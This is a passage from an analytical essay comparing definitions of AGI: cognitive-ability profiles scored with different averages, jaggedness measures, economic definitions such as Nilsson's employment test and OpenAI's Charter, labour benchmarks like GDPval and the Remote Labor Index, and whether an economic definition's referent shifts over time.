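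Adam Khoja, one of the co-authors, gave a 50% chance of a score of at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), an essay by Khoja and Hiscott, Khoja was more confident in this forecast because of newer models. The essay's subtitle describes AI as "already halfway to AGI", but a score of 57% does not mean that 57% of the work is done, because the remaining work may be harder.

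### How the average decides the verdict

If a machine scores 100% in nine of the ten abilities and zero in the tenth, its arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) is 90%. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, so a single zero makes it 0%. If the pass mark were 90%, the machine would count as AGI by the arithmetic mean but not by the geometric mean.

Hendrycks and his co-authors used the arithmetic mean but warned that a machine could score 90% overall with nothing for memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommended publishing the ten separate scores with the total. Their pass mark of 100% avoids the problem, because either mean reaches 100% only if every score does. The choice of mean matters when people say how close a machine is to AGI or set a lower pass mark. Under the arithmetic mean, a machine could reach Khoja's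 95% with only half marks for memory storage.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, by the computer scientist Fares Fourati, recalculates the totals using an adjustable average, in which a lower exponent gives low scores more weight. An exponent of 1 gives the arithmetic mean, 0 the geometric mean, and −1 the harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the lowest scores. Fourati starts from a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the published figure. The total falls to 50% with an exponent of one half, 16% with the geometric mean and nearly zero with the harmonic mean. Averaging over exponents from −1 to 1 gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

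GPT-5's geometric mean should be zero because it scored zero for memory storage. It is 16% only because Fourati replaced each zero with one in a million to keep the calculation stable. Using one in a thousand instead would give about 31%. The machine with nine perfect scores would get 25% by Fourati's method. GPT-5's combined figure depends less on the replacement value. It is roughly 22% if the zeros are left in and 29% if one in a thousand replaces them.

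When a scoring rule heavily penalizes the weakest score, the result also depends heavily on how the list divides the mind into abilities. If storage and retrieval counted as one ability, GPT-5 would score 20% for memory as a whole, and its geometric mean over nine abilities would rise from zero to about 54%.

Fourati supports the 24% figure by noting that GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, about 10% to 18%, are closer to it than to 58%. This is weak evidence because the two percentages measure different things, and a harder or easier set of puzzles would have given a different match. The better argument for a strict average is that abilities depend on one another. For example, a brilliant programmer who forgets each day's work overnight will struggle with a month-long project.

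### Jagged profiles

GPT-5's scores form a jagged profile, with some abilities far above others. The phrase goes back to a 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes the experiment, in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar.

People's abilities are uneven too, so jaggedness needs a baseline. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) compare a model's score on each task with the human average. They express the difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. On the AIME, an American mathematics contest, the human average was 6.24 points with a standard deviation of 3.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2, about two standard deviations above the average,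 but was about one below it on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was above the average on both, by 2.29 standard deviations on the AIME and 0.47 on ARC-AGI-1.

They then calculate a "jaggedness index", the standard deviation of these results. It fell from 1.50 for the older model to 0.91 for the newer one, so the newer one was smoother. The authors offer this only as an illustration of the method. Two tasks are far too few, and the comparison groups differ, since contestants in the AIME are much better at mathematics than the general public. The index also misses some unevenness because the authors cap each result at three standard deviations. A model that was four standard deviations above people at one task and forty above them at another would count as perfectly smooth.

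Jaggedness has been measured in AI systems from more than one company. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight abilities for several systems, including two Gemini 3 models. The systems differed in overall level but had broadly the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses. Factual memory, language and social understanding were among the strongest abilities, while planning and object permanence (the understanding that things still exist when out of sight) were among the weakest.

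Definitions that would pick out much the same people can disagree about AI systems, because the systems' abilities are jagged. An adult who writes excellent software can almost certainly remember yesterday's conversation and learn a new card game, so it hardly matters whether a test measures that person's work, memory or speed of learning. GPT-5 scored full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories, so a definition based on results could count it as close to AGI, while one based on continual learning could count it as far away.

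*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that a system that beats people in 80% of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%. A definition that requires expert performance at all tasks remains coherent, because a machine with uneven abilities just hasn't met it yet. But under that definition, one odd weakness would disqualify a machine that had transformed the world.

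In 2026 Morris and colleagues proposed treating the level of AGI as a "floor" of general ability, with spikes of higher ability in particular areas. If "floor" means the lowest score, this is stricter than the 2023 grid, which required a given level only on most tasks. They also warned that a machine with a modest floor and the right spikes could change society long before its floor reached human level.

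### Ten faculties and no total

DeepMind's 2026 framework doesn't calculate a total score, so it avoids having to choose which kind of average to use. Burnell and colleagues divide the mind into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

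In their procedure, testers first give the AI a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be secret, so that developers cannot train a model on the answers, and an independent body should check the tasks and the results. The testers then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school and are otherwise representative of the population. Finally, they work out what percentage of the sample the AI beats in each faculty and publish the ten percentages as a profile.

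Testing a sample of people would improve on Hendrycks's method by showing how people actually score. *A Definition of AGI* reports no scores for actual people, so readers can't tell from it whether a typical graduate would get 95% or 65%.

The paper profiles three imaginary systems but no real one, because many of the tests did not exist. The day after the paper's date, Burnell and colleagues announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Half of the ten faculties therefore lacked good enough tests when the framework appeared.

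A profile also leaves open what counts as AGI. Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median in any faculty has a significant weakness, and that one above the median in all ten would probably do well in many real situations. Even for a system at the 99th percentile in all ten, they would want further checks before drawing conclusions. A profile is a sensible way to describe a machine, but a contract or law that depends on the word "AGI" also needs a way to decide whether a system qualifies.

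### Which people?

Scoring above the median in all ten faculties is a higher standard than the median person meets. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in every one. Mental abilities tend to go together, so the real proportion is larger, but it must still be well below half. Burnell and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they describe a system above all ten medians as matching at least half the sample, because the system beats a different half of the people in each faculty.

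The "well-educated adult" is also more exceptional than the name suggests. Hendrycks and his co-authors explain that a score of 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything in the tests, not just anyone with a degree. Many graduates cannot do calculus or keep a steady rhythm, and the tests cover both.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that argues against building AGI, names types of AGI according to the human standard they meet. "Weak" AGI performs at the level of the average person, and "partial" AGI does most tasks at expert level with limited autonomy. "Full" AGI does roughly all human intellectual tasks on its own, at expert level or better.

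A machine that writes software better than 95% of professional programmers, and does every other mental task about as well as an adult with no special training, would be AGI if compared with the average person. Compared with experts, it would fall short in law, medicine, accountancy and almost everything else, so DeepMind's 2023 grid would rate it as Emerging AGI. It would not match the best human even at programming, and it would fall far short of humanity as a whole, which can draw on the best specialist in every field.

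Each comparison class suits a different purpose. The average adult is a reasonable standard for judging whether machines have the ordinary range of human abilities. An employer needs the comparison with experts, because jobs such as auditing a bank require expertise. The best human matters for questions about scientific discovery. Humanity as a whole is a poor standard for "human-level" AI, because no individual meets it. Genewein and colleagues' comparison with tens of thousands of experts comes closest to that standard, and it is a test for superintelligence.

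### Do human tests work on machines?

Repeating a long list of digits backwards is hard for people, and those who do it well tend to be good at other tasks that require holding information in mind. A few lines of code can reverse a million digits but do nothing else. A century of evidence from human volunteers supports the test's "construct validity" for people, meaning that it measures the ability it is supposed to measure, but it may not be valid for machines.

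The three frameworks differ in how they address this objection. Morris and colleagues accepted it in 2023 and wanted researchers to check psychological tests before using them on machines. They preferred realistic tasks that people value, even if these are harder to score. Passing such a task is more informative, though it is harder to explain why a system fails one.

Hendrycks and his co-authors test many small abilities separately, so that strength in one does not mask weakness in another. They also suggest rewording questions to detect whether a model has memorised the answers. These precautions make scores harder to inflate, but they don't show that a machine's abilities divide up in the same ten ways as a person's. They cite studies showing that the abilities of AI systems correlate closely with the computing power used to train them. Larger models are better at nearly everything, much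 as older children are both taller and better at reading, so the correlation might suggest a general factor like the one in people but doesn't establish one.

Burnell and colleagues are the most cautious of the three. They call their list a starting point and want testers to use varied formats and report how uncertain each result is. They admit that some machine abilities have no human equivalent, such as a chatbot's ability to receive text directly without seeing or hearing it. They also say that researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to real-world performance, and that anyone planning to use an AI for a particular job should also test it on that job. This is the right reply to the objection, but so far it is mostly a research plan.

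### The model or the whole system?

Besides a model, an AI product may contain a search engine, a calculator, a place to save notes and software that decides what the model sees. Hendrycks and his co-authors call some of these additions "capability contortions" because they use a strength to cover for a weakness. A company can put a whole project into the model's context window, the text it can take in at once, to make up for its inability to remember. It can add a web search to make up for unreliable recall. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that the first method takes a lot of computation and breaks down over days or weeks, and that the second does not give the model a memory of its own experience.

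Burnell and colleagues, by contrast, would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often do not reveal how the parts fit together and a result for the model alone would not describe the product people use. They compare the parts of a system to the modules of the human brain. But they concede that improving the software around the model then makes the model seem more intelligent, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator.

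The choice can change the result. Suppose an external notebook raised GPT-5's score for memory storage from zero to 30%. The arithmetic mean would rise only from 58% to 61%, but the geometric mean, which is 16% with Fourati's floor, would rise to about 55%. Counting a notebook as memory would then raise the geometric mean more than any improvement in the model's reasoning could.

People use notebooks too, and an assistant who looks up yesterday's meeting in a diary may do the job well. If the objection to contortions is that they fail on long projects, testers can check this by giving the machine a long project. But a definition that excludes a machine because of where its memory is stored, even when that memory works, is no longer about what the machine can do.

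The tools allowed in a test should depend on what the testers want to know. A system that can search the web will answer history questions without remembering any history. In 2023 Morris and colleagues suggested comparing a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids, because such a driver is the realistic alternative to the car. Burnell and colleagues would at least give the human volunteers the same tools as the machine. If no single set of tools is clearly right, testers can publish results for more than one, as ARC Prize did with GPT-6 Astra's two harnesses.

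## Definitions by economically valuable work

Economic definitions of AGI compare machines with people at paid work and leave open how the machine does it. They start from the same concern as an employer who needs a set of accounts and mainly wants to know whether a machine can prepare them, with little use for its scores in visual processing or working memory.

### Nilsson's employment test

In 2005 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs "must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", according to an extract in the Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*. Nilsson suggested measuring progress by the fraction of jobs machines could do acceptably.

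He gave 22 examples from America's Job Bank, a list of more than 1,500 jobs according to Nilsson (2008) in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*. They include computer programmer, paralegal, marriage counsellor, roofer's helper, dishwasher and home health aide. About eight of the 22 are mainly manual, so a machine without a body could do at most about 14 of them, or 64%.

Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too difficult. He replied that "humans do all of those things", which is true of humanity but not of any one person. *What is AGI?* (2013), an article from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, calls the test a bit "unfair" for this reason but still prefers it to the alternatives it considers, such as the coffee test. It suggests making a fixed list of important jobs and giving the machine a vocational exam for each, like the written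 and driving exams for a lorry licence.

Fifteen hundred separate programs, each built for one job, could pass the employment test although none of them was general. In a passage quoted in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), Nilsson argued instead for "general-purpose, educable systems" that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs. But the fraction of jobs a machine can do doesn't show how it came to do them. Ledger, the imaginary office system that cannot learn a card game, might do well on the desk jobs without being educable in Nilsson's sense.

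He also amended the test to count the jobs machines could do, whether or not anyone has automated them. If a hotel keeps its receptionist because guests like her, her job still counts as long as a machine could do it. MIRI notes that one of Nilsson's reasons was that many of the jobs of his day would probably disappear.

### The Charter, phrase by phrase

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI uses AGI to mean "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Estimating that chance requires knowing what would count as success, which almost every phrase of the definition leaves partly open.

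OpenAI's definition does not specify how autonomous a "highly autonomous" system must be. One system might need checking every hour, while another might run a department for a year. The plural "systems" could cover a collection of narrow programs, though the word "general" suggests that OpenAI meant something else.

"Outperform" is stricter than Nilsson's "acceptably", because a machine that only equals a paralegal does not outperform one. But the word could refer to quality, speed or cost. Suppose a translator charges $300 for a contract and takes two days, while a machine produces a slightly worse translation in a minute for $1. Many clients would choose the machine. A machine that translated slightly better than the person but cost $3,000 would outperform the translator on quality, but few clients would use it.

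"Humans" in the Charter's definition could mean the average worker in each occupation or the best one. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" paper matched the definition to its Virtuoso level, the 99th percentile of skilled adults, but reading "humans" as the average worker is at least as natural.

"Most" presumably means more than half, but the share depends on whether work is measured by hours or by wages. Suppose a town has 30 office workers who earn £60,000 a year each and 70 factory workers who earn £20,000 each, all working the same hours. If a machine outperforms people at all the office work and none of the factory work, it outperforms them at 30% of the work measured by hours, but about 56% measured by wages.

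| What one counts | Office | Factory | Machine's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of task | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Hours | 30 workers | 70 workers | 30% |
| Wages | £1.8 million | £1.4 million | 56% |
| Output, after the cost of supplies | £2 million | £3 million | 40% |

The machine does most of the town's work if one counts tasks or wages, but less than half if one counts hours or output. The Charter gives no reason to prefer any of these measures. Some forecasters use a stricter and clearer threshold. Aguilera Briones reports it as the ability to automate more than 90% of the economic roles of 2025, whether or not employers adopt the machines. This threshold still doesn't specify whether a role with one employee counts as much as a role with a million.

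"Economically valuable work" may or may not include physical work, which determines whether a program would be enough or a robot would be needed. It also may or may not include unpaid work. A nursery worker is paid to look after a two-year-old, while a father does nearly the same tasks at home unpaid. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) objects that the Charter's measure assumes that other kinds of work are less valuable. *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes a similar complaint about Nilsson's test, which counts paid jobs and ignores the unpaid work that people do online. Official national income figures also leave out housework without implying that it is worthless, but the word "valuable" makes the omission look like a judgement. What counts as valuable also changes over time.

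OpenAI's more recent statement of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), does not fill these gaps. It repeats the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone but does not define the term. Altman, the company's chief executive, had more freedom to leave AGI undefined there than in the agreement with Microsoft, where money depended on the definition.

### Tasks, occupations and revolutions

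Surveys of AI researchers usually use "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) instead of "AGI", and HLMI has had at least two meanings. In an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, it meant machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". In the 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, it meant that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The later definition is much more demanding because it requires every task rather than most professions and adds a condition about cost. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the older definition and then applies it to the 2023 results, which makes the forecast seem to be about an easier target.

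The 2023 survey also included a question about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The median date for an even chance of HLMI was 2047, compared with 2116 for full automation of labor.

These answers are inconsistent. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation better and more cheaply. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes the gap to full automation also requiring economic deployment, but respondents were told to consider feasibility rather than adoption in both cases. Presumably the two wordings brought different things to mind, perhaps puzzles and documents for "every task" and surgeons, plumbers and priests for "every occupation".

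The dates are now mainly of historical interest. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys alone, the median date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047, and the median date for full automation moved from 2164 to 2116. A newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 expert panel, also covered AI's effects on society. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century". Nobody can convert that forecast of AI's effects into a date for HLMI.

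In 2016, Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined "transformative AI" by its consequences, as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often translate this into a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, for example from 3% a year, at which an economy doubles in about 23 years, to 30%, at which it doubles in less than three.

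Transformative AI doesn't have to be general or resemble a person. A set of narrow programs that made energy almost free might qualify, but a machine that could do every job would not if its owners kept it in a laboratory. A machine's effects may also come long after the machine itself. After American factories adopted electricity, productivity across the sector took two to four decades to rise. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* therefore separates the date when a capability first exists from the dates when people deploy it widely and when society changes. The Charter and HLMI concern the capability, while transformative AI concerns the change in society, so a computer scientist who expects AGI in 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

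### Two measurements of the same models

OpenAI's attempt to measure economically valuable work is GDPval, a benchmark that Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues published in 2025. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals then compared an AI model's version with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it reported that the model scored 70.9%.

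The same model scored 2.5% on another benchmark, the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). It contains 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, mostly through the hiring site Upwork. They range from animated advertisements and architectural plans to data analysis and video games. Each includes a written brief, the client's files and the freelancer's finished work. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and a few took more than 100 hours.

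An AI agent gets the brief and files for a freelance project and produces its own version. Three people compare this with the freelancer's work and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The "automation rate" is the percentage of projects that pass by majority vote. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had a rate of 2.5%. The judges found poor quality in 46% of the AI deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. One common failure was an eight-second video when the client had ordered eight minutes.

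Mazeika and colleagues report that the judges agreed 94.4% of the time. This is weaker evidence of reliable judging than it seems, because nearly every project failed, and two people who each rejected 97% of the projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. The researchers also rechecked every deliverable marked as a success, which was a better safeguard.

By July 2026 the scores had risen. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for its Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These results predate GPT-6 Astra. Better models probably explain much of the increase, but the testers had also improved the software that ran the models as agents. Each agent could work on a project for up to 24 hours, and a separate AI critic sent the work back for revision until the critic approved it or the budget ran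 out.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index produce such different results mainly because they contain different work. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as a test of tasks that many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration, at which AI is strong. Much of the work in the Remote Labor Index is visual or audio, and an agent that can't check how a building looks from the other side can't correct the design. Each project is also a complete commission, so a good report fails if the spreadsheet delivered with it is corrupted.

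The length of the projects is a less likely explanation, although they take people longer than the tasks in earlier benchmarks. The Center for AI Safety found that models were no less likely to succeed at projects that had taken people longer. The models could finish coding work that takes people hours in minutes, but they could not transcribe music, which a professional can do quickly.

Neither benchmark is a fair sample of the economy. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Mazeika and colleagues left out tutoring because it involves dealing with a client, and project management because it involves a team. They also left out back-end web programming because judges could not easily assess it in a web browser. Leaving out this programming probably lowers the scores, since AI is good at programming, while leaving out tutoring and teamwork may raise them. In *What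 do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect AI to become more useful in practice as its scores on both benchmarks rise. But they consider the tasks too well defined and self-contained for a high score to show that AI could take over a whole profession. For example, the tasks come with written instructions, so they don't test whether AI can find out what a client wants, as a lawyer has to.

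The gaps in the Charter's wording also affect how to interpret the results. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects in 2025, but they were worth only $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%. Grok 4 completed more projects than GPT-5 but earned less, $858 against $1,180, so which of the two did better depends on whether one counts projects or earnings, as in the imaginary town.

The automation rate does not account for cost, and the testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 for each project, not far below the median price of $200 for a person. Mazeika and colleagues measure cost separately with "autoflation", the percentage by which the cost of the whole collection falls if the cheapest acceptable worker does each project. Suppose three projects cost $100, $200 and $700 when people do them. A machine does the first two acceptably, for $20 and $250, but fails at the third. Its automation rate is 67%, but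 the total cost falls only from $1,000 to $920, so autoflation is 8%.

Judging the work is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to automate that too. Its AI judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, nearly three times the score from human judges. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture supposedly showed was crude and unfinished. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right software to notice this, and AI agents are still poor at using such software. But the AI judge ranked the AI models in roughly the right order, so it is useful for comparing them, though not for deciding whether one has reached a threshold.

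### Doing the job and matching the mind

Economic definitions measure something people already care about. A government planning unemployment benefits, for example, needs to know which jobs machines can do. Results are also easier to interpret than scores on psychological tests, since a client can reject a floor plan without needing a theory of intelligence. *Generative AI vs. AGI* calls Nilsson's approach "pragmatic". On this view, AI has human-level general intelligence once it has made people obsolete in most practical activities, and no further test is necessary.

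Aguilera Briones objects that economic value is not a property of a mind. A supermarket that installs self-checkout tills needs fewer cashiers, but the tills are not as clever as cashiers, since the customers do much of the work. A machine could also be intelligent without displacing workers. Comforting a friend takes a good deal of intelligence and usually earns nothing. A machine that matched a person in every respect would displace nobody if it cost more to run than the person's wages.

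People might still have jobs even if machines were better than them at everything. The Foresight Institute article cites the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage. Suppose a machine can write ten reports or pack 20 boxes in an hour, and a person can write one report or pack ten boxes. In the time it takes to pack one box, the machine could write half a report, but the person could write only a tenth of one. As long as machines are scarce, it makes sense to have the person pack. The machines may not stay scarce for long if people can copy them cheaply.

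These cases are a strong objection to defining AGI by lost jobs or economic growth, but a weaker one to the Charter's definition, which refers to what systems can do. A self-checkout till does not outperform a cashier at the whole job, which includes calming an angry customer and spotting a forged banknote. A single system that outperformed people in most occupations would need a wide range of abilities. Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI that automated all current remote work "without overfitting" would probably have many of people's general mental skills. Overfitting here means preparing so closely for particular tasks that the skill does not carry over to others. The condition is necessary because a machine like Ledger might do the work through preparation alone.

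In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that definitions like the Charter's reduce scientific and social questions to economic ones and encourage researchers to pursue profitable work. This is a reason not to make economic value the goal of research, but a labour ministry could accept this argument and still use the Charter's definition to forecast unemployment.

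No single person could meet the Charter's standard, however, so it is a poor guide to when a machine matches a human mind. *A Definition of AGI* therefore distinguishes "human-level AI" from "economy-level AI" and measures only the former. A machine could reach human level and still lack the specialised knowledge that most jobs require, as a bright new graduate does.

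## Does economic value give the term a fixed referent?

The phrase "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's Charter comes without a date, although the work that people will pay for changes a great deal over time. The clearest statement of the resulting problem is a blog post by the computer scientist Julian Togelius (2024), *On the "economic definition" of AGI*. If a technology outperforms people at some kind of work, Togelius argues, "this work will simply cease to be so economically valuable", and people will find other work to do. In steps, the argument is:

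1. A system is AGI if it outperforms people at most economically valuable work.
2. How valuable a kind of work is depends on how scarce it is.
3. When machines take over a kind of work, it becomes cheap and people move to other work.
4. So the set of systems that qualify as AGI changes as machines improve, even if a given system stays the same.

Togelius observes that someone living a thousand years ago could hardly have imagined that few people would farm and that many would be management consultants, financial controllers or rheumatologists. He also imagines taking a language model to the distant past, with a computer and a big battery. It would have little economic use there, because it could not milk cows, harvest wheat or build a boat, and a poor economy can support only a few advisers. The same model could therefore do a large share of the valuable work in one century and almost none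 in another.

Step 4 implies only that the set of qualifying systems changes. Togelius goes further, finding it "preposterous" to claim that any technology would be better than people at work they invent in response to it, and he concludes that AGI is a useless concept. The set would stay empty only if people always found enough valuable work that machines cannot do. This is a prediction about future machines that the first three steps do not establish.

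### Value and scarcity

Nobody can live without water, but tap water costs almost nothing because it is plentiful. The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast applied the same idea to AI in an interview with two economists: "What is scarce tells you where the value will accrue."

A definition that refers to "most" valuable work needs amounts of value that add up to a total, and prices provide them. One could object that "valuable" means beneficial, whatever the price, in which case farming would be as valuable as ever, since everyone would starve without it. But benefits of this kind cannot be turned into shares of a total. Everyone would also die without clean water, so farming and water supply would each account for all the value in the economy.

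### What happened when machines took over work

The economist Alex Imas writes in *What will be scarce?* that about 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2% do today. Machines made food cheap, but people can eat only so much, so they spent a smaller part of their income on it. Workers moved to factories and later to services. Kohler writes in *Will we ever run out of new jobs?* that people have automated 90% of earlier jobs without causing permanent mass unemployment. Economists use the term "lump of labour fallacy" for the assumption that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that every job a machine takes is lost for good.

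Work that machines cannot do also becomes more expensive as other work becomes more productive. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol. Suppose a mill worker makes one shirt an hour, a barber gives one haircut an hour, and both earn the same. Ignoring cloth and rent, a haircut costs as much as a shirt. Then new machinery lets the mill worker make ten shirts an hour, and mill wages rise to match. Barbers still give one haircut an hour, but they will leave for the mill unless they earn more too, so a haircut comes to cost as much as ten shirts. If the town used to buy 100 shirts and 100 haircuts and now buys 200 shirts and 100 haircuts, shirts have fallen from half of its spending to a sixth.

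Prices are only part of the explanation. Imas cites an estimate by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that over 75% of the historical shift between sectors came from rising incomes, because people want different things as they get richer. The second premise should therefore say that value depends on both scarcity and what people want. This makes the argument slightly stronger, since a change in tastes can alter which work is valuable even if no machine has improved.

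It is harder to measure how much of today's work is new. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) compared successive editions of an index the US Census Bureau uses to classify the job titles people write on their forms. It estimated that about 60% of American employment in 2018 was in job titles added since 1940. The share was 74% for professionals and 46% for production workers. The additions included "airplane designer" and "tattooer" in 1950, "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "sommelier" in 2010.

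The 60% is approximate because the Census Bureau does not report how many people hold each title. If 60 of an occupation's 100 titles are new, the researchers assume that 60% of its workers hold them. Also, a new title doesn't always mean a new activity. People served wine for a living long before 2010, but too few called themselves sommeliers for the bureau to list them separately. Imas therefore overstates the finding when he writes that six out of ten of today's jobs "didn't exist in 1940".

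Autor and colleagues also looked for the causes of new work by comparing the text of US patents with job descriptions. They counted a patent as automation if it resembled workers' tasks, as a 1976 machine for processing mail did. They counted it as augmentation if it resembled what an occupation produces, as a 1999 method of repairing fingernails did. Augmentation led to new job titles, but automation did not, and it reduced employment in the occupations it affected.

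This finding counts against Togelius's view that people invent new work in response to the machines that replaced them. But the study compares occupations with one another, so it would not detect indirect effects, such as tractors creating jobs for manicurists by making food cheaper and leaving families with more money to spend. Autor and colleagues did find that rising demand for an occupation's output brings new job titles. In any case, the third premise requires only that people end up in other work, whatever created it.

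The value of a job can also change while its name stays the same. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) argues that AI will change what human expertise is worth, not simply eliminate jobs. Imas recounts two of the paper's examples. Accounting software took over the simpler tasks of bookkeeping clerks, so the remaining work became more specialised and better paid, and fewer people qualified for it. Inventory systems took over the harder tasks of warehouse workers, so more people could do the job and wages fell.

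### The farming machines

In a hypothetical economy, people do all the work and produce 100 units of value a year, 60 of them from farming. Machines then take over all the farming. The price of food falls to a tenth of its former level, while people eat the same amount. Later, the former farmers find new jobs that add 54 units of value.

| Stage | Machines' work | People's work | Machines' share |
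|---|---|---|---|
| Old prices | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Food at a tenth of the old price | 6 | 40 | 13% |
| New human work added | 6 | 94 | 6% |

The machines pass if the list of work is fixed to the jobs and values of one stated year, because they do 60% of the valuable work on it. They pass at first and then fail on the current-value reading, which counts whatever work is valuable at the time of judging, even though they plough and harvest exactly as before.

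The machines have already failed in the second row, before anyone has found a new job. A fall in price is therefore enough for the argument to hold, even if people never invent new kinds of work.

It is enough only if people do not buy much more of the cheaper product. In this example, people would have to eat nearly seven times as much food before farming was again worth more than everything else. If they ate ten times as much, farming would be worth its original 60 units. Nobody can eat that much, but people may have no such limit for other things. The economist Philip Trammell, in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, suggests extra years of life as one possibility. Machines that extended life cheaply might do a growing share of the valuable work as they improved, so the third premise is a good rule with possible exceptions.

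### Naming a year

Writing a year into the definition keeps its meaning from drifting. Some forecasters do this by defining AGI as the ability to automate more than 90% of the economic roles of 2025. If the definition also fixes how much each role counts, a machine that meets it will still meet it in later years.

A 2025 exchange on the forum LessWrong contains a good argument for using a fixed list. In *ParrotRobot's Shortform*, ParrotRobot (2025) wanted to measure value after the economy had adjusted to AI, while the commenter robo preferred to use today's values. If someone in 1800 could telephone the year 2025 and ask how much of its economy depended on mechanised farming, the answer would be a tiny share. The share for top hats would also be tiny, and the caller would wrongly conclude that neither was going to matter much to humanity.

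But old machinery can pass a fixed list too easily. If the list came from a time when most people farmed, tractors, harvesters and milking machines might do 60% of the work on it. That is "most" of the work, but nobody would call those machines AGI. Raising the threshold to 90% would exclude them, but it would not help with a sufficiently old list if Kohler is right that people have automated 90% of earlier jobs.

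Requiring a single system to do all the work is a better safeguard, because a combine harvester cannot weave cloth. This requirement works well for 2025, when people did thousands of different jobs, but badly for the imaginary economy, where one kind of work makes up more than half the list. Without it, ordinary software could meet the standard little by little. ParrotRobot describes a world in which programmers automate half of today's tasks over 50 years with technology much like today's. People there would feel that they had "gradually built more and more software", not that AGI had arrived.

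Developers can also prepare for a list that they know in advance. GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, is a small, fixed list of present-day work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* calls it the most promising benchmark of its kind, but reports that models overtook people on it shortly after its release. It considers benchmarks a fundamentally flawed way to predict when AI will be able to do people's jobs. Ledger, the imaginary office system that cannot learn a card game, could pass a test based on a list of 2025 desk jobs and still be useless for the desk jobs of 2035.

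Even so, a dated list is clearer than an undated one. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter edited by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, reports that the commentator Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at least met OpenAI's definition of AGI. Cotra disagreed. Because the Charter does not specify a year, two people can argue about this without noticing that they have different lists of work in mind.

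### Accepting that the referent changes

A changing referent is not necessarily a fault. The phrase "a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work" could keep the same meaning while referring to different things in different years, as "the world's tallest building" does. Togelius complains that the definition is "relative to a particular time and culture", but many useful words, such as "foreigner", are relative in the same way.

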